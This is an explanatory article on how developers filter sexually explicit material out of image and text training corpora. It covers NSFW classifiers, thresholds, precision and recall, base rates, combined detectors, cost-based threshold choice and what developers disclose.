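# Filtering sexually explicit content out of AI training data: classifiers, thresholds and human review

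## What filtering explicit material from training data involves

Image generators learn from huge collections of captioned pictures, and language models from huge collections of text. These collections, called training corpora, are mostly copied from the web, so they contain a great deal of pornography. Filtering means finding that material and removing it before training starts. Nobody can check billions of items by hand, so a classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples to tell one kind of item from another, makes the first judgement. The material it looks for is usually called NSFW ("not safe for work"), which here means mainly nudity and sexually explicit material, most of it legal. Some classifiers also count violence or abuse as NSFW.

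### From the web to the model

A developer may scrape a photograph of a woman sunbathing, captioned "Crete, day three", or get it in a ready-made dataset. *Mage-Flow* (2026), the technical report on an image generator of that name, describes starting with roughly 10 billion image–caption pairs from large open datasets. The team ran each pair through automatic checks for problems such as damaged files, blur and watermarks. One check compared the image's NSFW score, a number that usually runs from 0 (safe) to 1 (explicit), with a threshold, the score above which a filter flags an item. The team kept images that scored 0.1 or less, so the sunbathing photograph would stay if it scored 0.07 but would be removed with its caption if it scored 0.15. About 1.3 billion pairs remained after all the checks, the removal of near-duplicates and some additions.

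People can take part in filtering at two points. Some developers send items whose scores fall in a middle range, the review band, to human reviewers, who decide on each one. Others use people earlier, to help train the classifier, as OpenAI did in 2022 for its image generator DALL·E 2. Its staff defined what counted as sexual or violent, gathered a few hundred examples and counter-examples for each category, and trained a first classifier. Labellers then reviewed images the classifier had probably got wrong, and the team retrained it on their labels. In the final pass over hundreds of millions of images, the classifier's score determined which ones were removed.

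OpenAI also tested the filter's effect by training two copies of an earlier model, GLIDE, with identical settings, one on the filtered images and one on the unfiltered images. The filtered copy generally produced less explicit or graphic content when prompted for it. Comparing the two copies allowed OpenAI to separate the filter's effect from that of other parts of the training.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI company Reflection filtered web pages for its language model Beam. Reflection started with 245 billion raw pages, extracted their text and removed exact copies, which left 97 billion documents. It then assigned scores to each document, sorted the documents by subject, and applied separate rules and thresholds to each subject. The English text shrank from about 111 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) to fewer than 10 trillion. These thresholds were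 based on quality, not sexual content.

The best-documented filter for removing a topic from training text concerns biology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter meant to keep a language model from learning things that might help someone make a biological weapon. The filter began with a blocklist, a list of words that count against a document whatever the context. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these words to be flagged and were kept without further checks. The rest could go to a classifier, which used the meaning of the text to estimate the probability that it contained such information, and documents above a threshold were removed. In the last phase of training, the blocklist alone removed 9.36% of documents, and adding the classifier reduced that to 4.96%. A filter for explicit text can work the same way, with the classifier able to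 clear a page on breast screening that the blocklist had flagged.

### What the threshold decides

A higher threshold removes less material because the filter flags only items that score above it, and fewer items score above 0.9 than above 0.1.

Published thresholds are hard to compare because a stricter filter can mean a higher or a lower number. In Mage-Flow's table of settings, tightening the filter for ugly pictures means raising a minimum score from 4.5 to 6.5, while tightening the filter for watermarks means lowering a maximum from 0.5 to 0.05. The NSFW limit is also a maximum, so lowering it makes the filter stricter. The word "conservative" is used inconsistently too. OpenAI used it for a threshold low enough to catch nearly everything, which also removed many harmless images. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), a paper on the safety of fast image generators, uses it for a cut-off of 0.2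 on the dataset LAION-Pop, where more than 90% of the images score lower and are kept.

Wherever a developer draws the line, the filter makes two kinds of mistake. It leaves in some explicit items (false negatives) and removes some harmless ones (false positives). NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, said in a 2024 report on synthetic content that no practical classifier has zero error, so a developer has to weigh one kind of mistake against the other.

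As an example of how people measure a filter's performance, suppose a corpus holds 1,000 images, of which 50 are explicit. The base rate, or share of explicit images, is 5%. The filter flags 80 images, and 40 of them are explicit.

- **Recall** is the share of the explicit images that the filter flagged: 40 out of 50, or 80%. Ten stay in the corpus.
- **Precision** is the share of the flagged images that really are explicit: 40 out of 80, or half.
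- **The false positive rate** is the share of the harmless images that the filter flagged: 40 out of 950, or about 4%.

So the same filter keeps 96% of harmless images, yet half of the images it removes are harmless. This happens because harmless images outnumber explicit ones by nineteen to one, and the harmless share of removals rises as explicit material gets rarer. Lowering the threshold raises recall or leaves it unchanged, and usually lowers precision. Each classifier scores images on its own scale, so a score of 0.3 doesn't necessarily mean a 30% chance that the image is explicit.

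### Explicit, illegal and toxic

Adult pornography, nude photography and erotic fiction are mostly legal, so a developer that removes them is following its own policy and can set the threshold to fit that policy.

Possessing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is a crime, and viewing it generally is too, which, as NIST points out, makes detection tools hard to build or test. Developers can find known material through hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of files already identified as illegal. An NSFW filter can't replace this step. LAION-5B, a dataset of images and text that many developers used, still contained some CSAM after its makers tried to remove explicit and harmful content, and they later withdrew it. Intimate pictures published without the subject's consent are hard to classify as legal or illegal, because the image itself seldom shows whether the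 subject consented.

Toxic language means insults, threats, slurs and the like. It can appear without sexual content, as in a racist rant, and many erotic stories contain none of it. Studies often group the two together as "unsafe". Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, used a model to label nearly 8 million images under nine headings, among them hate, self-harm, nudity and sexual content. Weapons made up 37.5% of the images labelled unsafe. A contamination rate, meaning the share of a training set that a classifier labels unsafe, can therefore be a poor measure of how much pornography the set contains.

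### Filtering the data and blocking the output

Developers filter training data before the model learns from it. People easily confuse this step with later safeguards. In safety training, the developer further trains a model that has already learned from its corpus, so that it refuses certain requests or becomes less able to generate certain concepts. Once the model is in use, a prompt filter checks what users type, and an output filter checks what the model produces. *Prevention in Generative AI Services*, a policy brief from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), lists monitoring training datasets separately from blocking prompts and outputs.

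The distinction between filtering training data and adding later safeguards matters when someone claims credit for a result. *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), from Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image generators, describes three steps. The company filters nude and pornographic material out of its data, then fine-tunes the model (trains it further on a small, chosen set), and then supplies filters for use after release. It reports 77 to 98% fewer vulnerabilities to abusive requests, but that figure compares its models before and after fine-tuning, so it doesn't measure the effect of the data filter. Similarly, a chatbot's refusal to write erotica is not evidence that its training data contained none.

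### Reasons to filter

The most obvious reason to filter explicit material is to stop a model from producing explicit images. OpenAI expected an unfiltered DALL·E 2 to make them on request, and worried that it might also return them for innocent prompts. The experiment by Friedrich and colleagues supports the first concern more than the second. They trained the same image generator on corpora that differed in size and in the share of unsafe images. On a test in which nine in ten prompts tried to provoke unsafe images, the rate of unsafe output rose from 16.6% with no flagged images in the corpus to 26.4% with 9.6% flagged. With harmless prompts, it stayed at about 1% for every corpus. These figures cover all nine categories of unsafe content, so they are only indirect evidence about sexual content, but they suggest that filtering mostly affects what determined users can get.

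They also show that a model trained on filtered data can still produce the kind of material that was filtered out. NIST explains this in part by noting that a generator can combine things it learned separately, such as ordinary pictures of children and sexual pictures of adults. Black Forest Labs cites the same possibility as a reason for removing legal pornography.

A second reason to filter is legal, though it applies mainly to illegal material. A third is that removing what a model has learned is much harder than training it on more data later, which is why OpenAI set its threshold low.

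That argument is strongest for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, note that most closed models come with built-in filters on inputs and outputs, while developers who build on open models have to find and add their own. People who run a model on their own computers can leave the filters off or retrain the model, and its maker can't recall the copies. Material the model never learned is at least not already there for them to bring out.

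It is less clear how well this protection lasts. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered language models withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on biology text, where earlier safeguards tended to fail within several hundred. The protection was more fragile in images. When Friedrich and colleagues took the model trained without flagged images and fine-tuned it on a small, entirely safe set of real pictures, its unsafe output rose by 8.7 percentage points. One possible explanation, which neither experiment tested directly, is that specialist facts about viruses are harder to restore than the ability to draw a naked body, which a generator can partly assemble from other things it has learned.

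### Reasons for restraint

Every filter removes some acceptable data. OpenAI's filtering removed about 5% of its dataset, and most of the removed images did not break its rules.

Filtering can remove a larger share of the images of women than of men. OpenAI counted words in the captions before and after filtering and found that "woman" had become 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent. It suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised settings more often, and that its classifiers might also have been biased. The company offset much of the effect by reweighting, which makes some of the remaining images count for more in training.

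Filtering can also remove knowledge of the subject itself. The biology experiment worked because a model learns little about a subject that is missing from its training data. This was intended, but with sex it is often a drawback, since people ask language models about contraception, consent or a worrying symptom. A filter that can't distinguish a clinic's page from a porn site's will remove both. Reflection found a similar problem with quality filters. It calculated that a widely used set of rules, at its standard settings, would have discarded 80 to 88% of the text in the mathematical, scientific and programming web pages it wanted to keep. Filters tuned to the average page can do badly on unusual ones. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still use information placed in the prompt, so some lost knowledge can be restored that way, both by a patient with a question and by someone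 the filter was meant to stop.

### What developers disclose

How much this matters for a given model depends on the developer's classifier and threshold, but recent reports often omit both. Reflection's November 2026 report on Beam is well over a hundred pages long and gives the precision (98.2%), recall (96.5%) and share of good pages lost (0.06%) for the tool that discards blank pages from scanned documents. Its passage on safety filtering states that the company filtered NSFW content from the corpus, but doesn't name a classifier or a threshold.

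Reports on image generators are often just as brief. The filtering passage in *From Corpora to Co-Evolving Capabilities* (2026) mentions "an NSFW detector" and a keyword filter, while the one in *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) cites the classifier but gives no cut-off. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which grades AI companies on openness, found that training data is among the things they reveal least. Their average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year.

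The EU requires makers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data. The form for this summary has a box for measures against illegal content, but the instructions expressly excuse companies from giving specifics about internal practices. In its *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for FLUX 3, Black Forest Labs says it follows the law and best practice through "preprocessing, deduplication and filtering".

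An outsider can't tell from statements like these how much explicit material the filter left in, or whose harmless pictures it removed. Mage-Flow's published limit of 0.1 is more useful, but a threshold means little without its classifier, because two classifiers can give the same photo of a sunbather very different scores.

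## How classifiers score images and text

Two classifiers can classify the photo of the sunbather differently because they use different information. Some process the photo's pixels, some use a numerical summary of the photo made by another model, and some detect only particular body parts. The same few image classifiers, most of them free to download, appear in many papers on training data.

### A network with five categories

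A convolutional neural network takes in the pixels of an image, usually resized to a standard size. It passes small filters over the image, each of which responds to a simple pattern such as an edge. Later layers combine these responses into larger shapes, and the last layer turns them into scores. Developers train the network on labelled images, adjusting the filters until its scores fit the labels.

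*NSFW Detection Machine Learning Model*, by the developer GantMan, describes one such network. It has five categories: neutral images, harmless drawings, pornographic drawings ("hentai"), pornographic images, and "sexy" images, which are explicit but not pornographic. The network gives each image one score per category, and the five scores add up to 1. GantMan reports that it put 93% of test images in the right category.

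Users of the network must turn those five scores into one decision. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) counted an image as NSFW if its porn score exceeded 0.7. In *mOSCAR*, a paper on a multilingual dataset of web pages with images, Futeral, Zebaze and colleagues (2024) used a version of the same network but applied a threshold of 0.8 to the sum of the porn and hentai scores. Only the second rule would flag an erotic illustration that scores 0.5 for hentai, 0.35 for porn and 0.15 for harmless drawing, because its combined porn and hentai score is 0.85. Neither rule would flag an image that the network places firmly under "sexy".

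### LAION's detector

LAION, the group behind LAION-5B, built its detector on CLIP, a model that converts images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images to give each image and its caption similar embeddings. The version LAION used converts each image into 768 numbers.

The detector takes only those 768 numbers, not the image itself. According to NVIDIA's *nemo_curator.models.nsfw*, a page of software documentation, the detector's layers reduce the 768 numbers to 64, expand them to 512, then reduce them to 256 and finally to one, which a last function converts to a value between 0 and 1. The detector has about 214,000 adjustable weights, while CLIP has hundreds of millions. LAION trained only this small network and left CLIP unchanged, or "frozen".

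The detector is attractive because scoring existing embeddings for nudity takes very little extra computation. According to *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022), computing the embeddings for the whole dataset took a week on 32 powerful processors, but LAION wanted them anyway to make the collection searchable. NVIDIA's *NSFW Classifier* page still offers the detector as part of a toolkit for preparing training data.

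LAION also used CLIP to find training examples. It searched an earlier dataset for images whose embeddings were close to those of keywords for five categories similar to GantMan's, so many of the labels came from CLIP's associations with those keywords. It then added paintings and anime from two other collections, for a total of about 682,000 images, about 208,000 of them in the porn category.

LAION trained its first detector, a convolutional network, on this collection and tested it on 5,000 images that people had checked. It flagged 96.45% of the NSFW images, which this time included "sexy" ones, and 7.96% of the safe ones. At those rates, it would flag 48 of the 50 explicit images in the earlier 1,000-image example, along with 76 of the 950 harmless ones. For the CLIP-based detector that replaced it, *Into the LAIONs Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) cites LAION's figure of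 96.1% accuracy on 3,000 hand-labelled images, but that figure doesn't show how many of the errors were missed NSFW images and how many were safe images wrongly flagged.

Leu and colleagues tested the CLIP-based detector only on harmless pictures. With a threshold of 0.7, it flagged one of 11,685 pictures without people, but 834 of 11,106 web pictures with people. To find out why, they covered random parts of each flagged picture and measured how the score changed. Faces mattered most. In one picture, the score depended on one person's face even though the person next to them was wearing much less.

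### Similarity to fixed concepts

The image generator Stable Diffusion comes with a safety checker that blacks out pictures it flags. Its purpose is to block output, but LAION filtered one of its earlier datasets in a similar way. The checker also starts from a CLIP embedding, and it needs no further training. Since CLIP can embed words as well as pictures, the makers embedded a set of sexual concepts once and stored the results. The checker compares each new picture with every stored concept by computing the cosine similarity of the two lists of numbers, a and b:

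similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top line multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the two lists, so only their direction affects the result. A result of 1 means they point the same way. Hugging Face's *safety checker* code names the function "cosine_distance", although a higher value means a closer match. The checker flags the picture if its score for any concept exceeds that concept's threshold.

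The makers published the stored numbers without the words behind them. Published counts of the concepts differ. Leu and colleagues count 17, while Qu, Shen and colleagues count 20 in *UnsafeBench* (2024) and give "nude" and "sex" as examples. A copy of the code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, has room for 17 concepts plus three under "special care", which probably explains the difference.

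This method makes some strange mistakes. The checker flagged 131 of Leu and colleagues' pictures without people. It also mistook sausages, bananas and doughnuts for nudity, and in the doughnut pictures the hole raised the score. The other two classifiers in the test flagged no pictures that showed only food. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023) decided against using the checker in their experiments for *Safe Latent Diffusion* because of its high false positive rate, though they thought it good enough for warning users.

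### Finding exposed body parts

NudeNet's detector returns a list of boxes on the picture, each with a label, such as an exposed or covered breast, and a confidence score. The labels let a developer write a rule about nudity in ordinary terms. Futeral and colleagues flagged a picture if any of the sensitive "exposed" labels scored above 0.5. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitals and let other provocative pictures pass.

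This kind of detector can miss a sexual act if no bare body part is visible. It can also detect body parts where there are none. Futeral and colleagues got many false positives from pictures without people.

Several studies test an older NudeNet program that gives the whole image a single label. Qu and colleagues describe it as built on a network called Xception, while *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024) describes its version as built on ResNet-50. Two papers that report results for "NudeNet" may therefore have tested different programs.

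### Models that apply a written policy

A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt as input and outputs text, so a developer can define "explicit" in the prompt and change the definition without retraining the model. LlavaGuard, a family of open models, outputs a safety rating, a category and a short reason. Google's ShieldGemma 2 outputs "yes" or "no" for whether an image breaks a given policy, and the probability of "yes" can serve as the score.

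The wording of a prompt affects how well a model classifies images. Qu and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4V three prompts and measured its answers with the F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R) and is low if either is low. GPT-4V scored 0.61 when asked only to classify images as safe or unsafe, 0.68 when also given written definitions, and 0.71 when also told to forget its own definition.

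PerspectiveVision is an open model trained to follow whatever policy it receives. Its training prompts listed the forbidden categories in shuffled order and left some out. When the remaining categories no longer covered what was wrong with a picture, the correct answer changed to "safe", so the model could not succeed by memorising which pictures were bad.

Large models are expensive to use for filtering. In 2024, processing 1,000 images with GPT-4V cost about $20 and took about 50 minutes. At that price, processing the 10 billion pairs that Mage-Flow's developers started with would have cost $200 million. Developers can avoid that charge by running smaller models themselves, but these still need far more computing per image than LAION's detector does once the embeddings have been computed.

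### How the image classifiers compare

UnsafeBench, Qu and colleagues' test set, allows a direct comparison. They turned 11 categories from OpenAI's content policy for DALL·E, including sexual content, violence, hate and self-harm, into 158 search terms. They used these to collect real images from LAION-5B and AI-generated ones from the gallery site Lexica. Two of three researchers labelled each image by hand, and the third labelled it if they disagreed. About 10,000 images remained after the team discarded unclear ones, and 40% of those were unsafe. The three labellers worked from the same definitions but agreed only moderately (0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

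These are the F1 scores for sexual images:

| Classifier | Real images | AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|
| LAION's detector | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| NudeNet (whole-image version) | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| LLaVA (open vision-language model) | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4V | 0.87 | 0.83 |

The Stable Diffusion checker did better than LAION's detector in this comparison, but both of them and NudeNet did worse on AI-generated images than on real ones. LAION's detector and NudeNet were trained only on real images, and Qu and colleagues noticed that they often missed nudity in a painterly style or in grids of small pictures. This weakness matters more as generated images spread across the web and into new training corpora. A classifier trained only on generated images showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.69 on real images and 0.82 on generated ones.

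Sexual content was among the easier categories for classifiers to detect. On hateful images, no classifier scored above 0.53 overall. GPT-4V missed some neo-Nazi symbols, as did Q16, a CLIP-based classifier for "morally negative" pictures.

The figures are better for ranking classifiers than for predicting how they would perform on a real corpus. Explicit images are much rarer on the web than in UnsafeBench, which would lower precision. But the harmless images in UnsafeBench came from searches for unsafe ones, so they are probably harder to tell apart from unsafe images than ordinary web images are. Newer models still miss explicit images. In *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that classifiers, including GPT-4o and Gemini, missed between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual images in a synthetic test set.

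### Word lists

A blocklist is the simplest text filter. It needs no training, and anyone can see why it removed a page.

Keyword filtering catches a lot of pornography. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to label 3 million web pages and classed 2.2% of those from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of the web, as harmful sexual content. The share was 0.5% in C4 and 0.9% in FineWeb, two corpora made by filtering Common Crawl by keyword, among other methods. Much of the sexual content left in these two corpora was subtler, such as racy descriptions of people.

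Sex education and pornography use many of the same nouns. Mendu and colleagues give the example of a Utah State University page about the effects of pornography on relationships, which almost any word list would flag. A guide to using condoms may contain half a dozen listed words, while an erotic story full of euphemisms contains none. The difference is whether the text informs or arouses, and readers judge that from how the sentences fit together, which a word list ignores.

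Requiring more matches helps only a little. Because "breast" is often innocent, Futeral and colleagues removed a page only if it contained at least two different words from a list of toxic terms. They then read 1,000 removed pages in English and 1,000 in French, and found toxic content in 568 of the 2,000. For pornography, they used a stricter pattern that removed a page after a single match, and accepted that it would probably remove harmless pages by communities that use explicit words in a non-sexual way.

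### Classifiers for text

A fastText classifier, named after a software library from Facebook, learns a list of numbers for each word and, optionally, for short sequences of words. It averages these lists over the whole page and computes a score from the average. Because it learns from labelled pages, "clinic" and "symptoms" can lower the score while "penis" raises it. It runs quickly on ordinary processors, so it suits billions of pages, but averaging loses nearly all word order.

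Detoxify uses transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, so each word's effect on the scores depends on the words around it. Its developers trained it on online comments that people had rated, and it gives separate scores for categories such as insults, threats and obscenity. Google's Perspective API is a similar tool offered as an online service. Users send it text and get back scores for attributes such as toxicity and profanity.

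Tools designed for comments have trouble with whole web pages. To test Perspective, Mendu and colleagues split each page into 500-character pieces and used the highest score of any piece. On 491 pages that two experts had labelled for five kinds of harm, Perspective had a precision of 80% and a recall of 51% at a threshold of 0.4, so it missed about half of the harmful pages. Perspective was not built to detect some of those harms, such as misinformation.

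Their own classifier, HarmFormer, processes up to 1,024 tokens of a page, perhaps 750 English words. It assigns the page one of three labels in each of five categories: sexual content, hate and violence, ideological harm (such as misinformation), illegal activities and self-harm. "Safe" means that the page has nothing to do with the subject. "Topical" means that the page discusses it, as in pages on sexual health, consent or nudity in art. "Toxic" means that the page is harmful, which here includes ordinary pornography as well as abusive language. A developer can then remove the Toxic pages and keep the Topical ones, whereas a filter with only two labels may group them together.

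Topical pages are common enough to make this worthwhile. Mendu and colleagues found roughly one Topical page about sex for every four Toxic ones in Common Crawl. In FineWeb, Topical pages outnumbered Toxic ones, 1.4% to 0.9%.

On sexual content, HarmFormer had a precision of 92% and a recall of 88%, better than on any other subject except possibly self-harm, where both figures were 88%. On hate and violence, its precision was only 59% and its recall 44%, often because it mistook reports of hateful acts for hateful pages. The correct answers came from GPT-4o, which had also labelled the training pages, so these figures measure how well a small model copies a large one. When Mendu and colleagues compared GPT-4o's own labels for sexual content with the experts' judgements, the labels had a precision of 89% and a recall of 87%.

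On a separate set of 1,680 short texts from OpenAI, HarmFormer flagged 84% of the harmful texts, while Perspective flagged 55%. But HarmFormer's precision was lower (64% against 82%). About 36% of the texts it flagged were harmless, which is a high share for a tool meant to avoid flagging harmless text.

### Combining detectors

Because each classifier has its own weaknesses, dataset builders often run two or more. They must then decide whether one flag is enough to remove an item or whether the classifiers need to agree.

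Suppose two detectors each catch 90% of explicit images and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones, and that their mistakes are unrelated. In a corpus of 1,000 images, 50 of them explicit, either detector alone would flag 45 explicit images and about 48 harmless ones. If the filter requires both detectors to flag an image, recall falls to 81% (90% of 90%), or about 40 explicit images, but the filter wrongly flags only two or three harmless ones. If one flag is enough, the filter catches 99% of the explicit images but wrongly flags about 93 harmless ones.

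Real detectors often misclassify the same images, so the gains are usually smaller than this. Even so, a single detector always flags at least as many images as a rule that requires detectors to agree, and at most as many as a rule that accepts a flag from any of them.

For mOSCAR, Futeral and colleagues flagged an image as explicit only when two classifiers agreed. The five-category network's combined porn and hentai scores had to exceed 0.8, and then NudeNet had to detect an exposed body part with a score above 0.5. They had found that the first network was biased by gender and that NudeNet gave false positives on pictures without people. Combining the two makes sense because their faults differ. A vase that NudeNet mistakes for a body will probably get a low porn score, and NudeNet will usually detect nothing exposed on a clothed woman whom the first network flags.

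The team then checked samples by hand. They found nothing explicit among 1,000 images that remained, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, which would be more than 3 million pictures in a dataset of 1.15 billion. Of 1,000 removed images, 63.4% were NSFW. Some of the others may have been removed because they were on the same page as a flagged picture, since the team deleted whole pages.

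*MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an open dataset for image generators, describes the opposite rule, which removes an image if any one of three detectors flags it. One detector was the team's own, and another came from the dating app Bumble. The third, Falcon, outputs only yes or no, so it has no threshold to adjust. Together they removed 1.19 million images, about 1% of the pool. The team accepted some wrong flags in order to miss fewer unsafe images. Many of the images Falcon rejected were only mildly unsafe or not clearly unsafe. A wrong flag also does less damage in MONET, where it removes one picture, than in mOSCAR, where it also removes a page of text.

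### What a score leaves out

Aubin and colleagues found many nude sculptures and paintings among the pictures just above Bumble's cut-off. Riccio and colleagues tested three classifiers, including Bumble's, on 143 contemporary artworks that social media platforms had censored. The classifiers flagged between 21.5% and 47.9% of the works. Bumble's flagged the fewest, but it also flagged only 72% of a set of pornographic pictures, so it was more lenient about nudity in general and no better at recognising art. The three classifiers agreed on 60 of the artworks, flagging five and passing 55, and disagreed on the other 83.

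Further training on paintings and pornography didn't stop the classifiers from flagging artistic nudity. Afterwards each classifier passed around 60% of the censored works, down from 78.5% for Bumble's. Riccio and colleagues concluded that the image alone may not contain enough information to tell art from pornography. Comparing each picture's CLIP embedding with phrases such as "Fine Art Nudity" and "Porn" raised the share of works that passed to 84.7%, but caught only 82.8% of the pornography, compared with 95.8% for NudeNet.

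Researchers also disagree about which images a classifier should flag. Riccio and colleagues treat every artistic nude as safe, but Qu and colleagues count nudity as unsafe even in a painting. If NudeNet passes a painted nude, the first team counts the result as correct and the second counts it as an error. Better training can't settle this disagreement, because it is about policy.

Medical pictures raise a similar difficulty. A photograph in a leaflet on breast surgery shows the nudity that NudeNet's detector is trained to find. Google's commercial SafeSearch service has a separate medical category, but GantMan's network and NudeNet have none. The caption or surrounding page would often make the picture's purpose obvious, but most image classifiers process only the image. They therefore also miss abusive captions on harmless pictures. Birhane and colleagues found that filtering LAION's data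 by image score alone left hateful text behind.

Neither an image nor its caption shows whether the people pictured consented, and LAION acknowledges in its documentation that people in its dataset may not have agreed to the upload. An NSFW score also doesn't give anyone's age. Futeral and colleagues used a separate classifier, from the child-safety organisation Thorn, to look for CSAM. According to Leu and colleagues, age, gender and skin tone influence the mistakes that classifiers make.

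Finally, people disagree about what is explicit. Leu and colleagues ask which body parts must be bare for a picture to count as NSFW. The answer varies between cultures, but a classifier applies the one in its training labels. Mendu and colleagues trained HarmFormer on English pages and admit that their categories don't account for local sensitivities. Their example is a page recommending head massages, which could offend readers in cultures where the head is sacred.

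## What moving the threshold does

Once a classifier has scored the images in a corpus, the developer must choose the score at which removal starts. Moving this threshold changes how many images are removed, but not how the classifier ranks them.

### Recall, precision and the base rate

Precision, recall and the false positive rate are ratios calculated from four counts: explicit images the classifier flags (true positives, TP), explicit images it misses (false negatives, FN), harmless images it flags (false positives, FP) and harmless images it does not flag (true negatives, TN).

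recall = TP / (TP + FN)

false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall depends only on the explicit images and the false positive rate only on the harmless ones. A developer can therefore carry both figures over from a test set to a corpus, as long as the two contain similar kinds of images. Precision doesn't carry over, because it also depends on how common explicit images are. If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

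precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Test sets often contain far more unsafe material than the web does, which makes a filter's precision higher on the test set than it would be on web data. Liu, Zhang and Long (2026), in *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, built a test set from generated images, 54% of them sexual, violent or otherwise unsafe. At that proportion, a filter with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% would have a precision of 99%. With the same recall and false positive rate, its precision would be 65% in a corpus where 2% of the images are explicit, and 8% where 0.1% are.

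Accuracy, the share of all items that a filter classifies correctly, is even less informative when explicit material is rare. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) tested a ten-keyword filter on 1.7 million comments from news sites, of which 5.9% were toxic. The filter was nearly 95% accurate but found only 33% of the toxic comments. A filter that flagged nothing would have been 94% accurate. EU law requires online platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation, and Wei and colleagues argue that regulators should interpret the word as precision and recall.

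### A hypothetical billion images

Suppose a corpus of a billion images contains 20 million explicit ones (2%) and 980 million harmless ones. The recall and false positive rates in this table are invented, but they change with the threshold as real ones do.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Explicit images removed | Harmless images removed | Precision | Explicit images missed | Explicit share of what is left |
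|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70% | 0.1% | 14.0 million | 0.98 million | 93% | 6.0 million | 0.61% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 1% | 18.0 million | 9.8 million | 65% | 2.0 million | 0.21% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 5% | 19.6 million | 49 million | 29% | 0.4 million | 0.04% |

At a threshold of 0.9, the filter removes few harmless images but leaves 6 million explicit ones in the corpus. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 leaves only 400,000 explicit images, but more than two thirds of what the filter removes is then harmless.

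Precision is an average over everything the filter removes, so it understates how many harmless images the last reduction in the threshold removes for each explicit one. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 removes another 4 million explicit images and 8.8 million harmless ones, or about 2.2 harmless images for each explicit one. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 removes another 1.6 million explicit images and 39.2 million harmless ones, or 24.5 harmless images for each explicit one. The ratio rises because a good classifier gives most explicit images high scores, which leaves fewer of them among the growing number of harmless images at lower scores.

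The extra explicit images that a filter catches at a lower threshold are also often mild. When Aubin and colleagues sorted the images in MONET's pool by their own detector's score, the content changed gradually from clearly safe to clearly explicit, and the images just past the cut-off were only mildly unsafe. This makes the last lowering of the threshold seem even less worthwhile, though not always, because classifiers also give low scores to some hard pornography, such as images in an unfamiliar style.

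### What a threshold implies about costs

Whether 24.5 harmless images is too many depends on what the filter is for. The computer scientist David Forsyth made this point about early pornography detectors at a US workshop on protecting children online. *Categorization of Images* (2002) describes his example, a detector that looked for large patches of skin and could catch about 70% of pornographic pictures with 4% false positives, or about 90% with 8%. An employer who reviews a weekly folder of flagged pictures can accept the lower recall, because one caught picture is enough to start a conversation, but will stop looking if the folder is full of false positives such as apple pies, which Forsyth's own program often mistook for torsos. Someone who wants no pornography to get through must accept more false positives, and may never find out what else the filter blocked. A developer filtering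 a training corpus is usually closer to the second case.

Costs make the choice precise. Let c_r be the cost of wrongly removing a harmless image, c_m the cost of missing an explicit one, and p the probability that a particular image is explicit. Removing the image is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_r. Keeping it is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × c_m. Removal is the cheaper choice when

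p × c_m > (1 − p) × c_r

Moving the terms with p to the left gives p × (c_r + c_m) > c_r, so the developer should remove the image when

p > c_r / (c_r + c_m)

The usual source for this rule is Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. A threshold of 0.1 implies that a miss is nine times as bad as a wrong removal, since 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. A threshold of 0.98 implies that a wrong removal is 49 times as bad as a miss, since 49 / (49 + 1) = 0.98.

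Following the rule can mean removing an image that is probably harmless. With a threshold of 0.1, a developer would remove an image with only a 15% chance of being explicit. Elkan points out that it can also be rational for a bank to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

The cost c_r is how much worse it is to remove a harmless image than to keep it, and c_m is how much worse it is to keep an explicit image than to remove it. An explicit image may also teach a model something useful about anatomy, and a developer who values that should subtract the benefit from c_m. Both costs can vary between images. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes that each item can have its own threshold. A photograph of a rare skin disease is harder to replace than another beach picture, so a developer could reasonably keep it at a higher score.

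The rule counts each miss as equally harmful, however many others there are. But a generator might learn most of what it will ever learn about nudity from the first million explicit images, and removing some of the rest would then reduce the harm by less than the rule implies.

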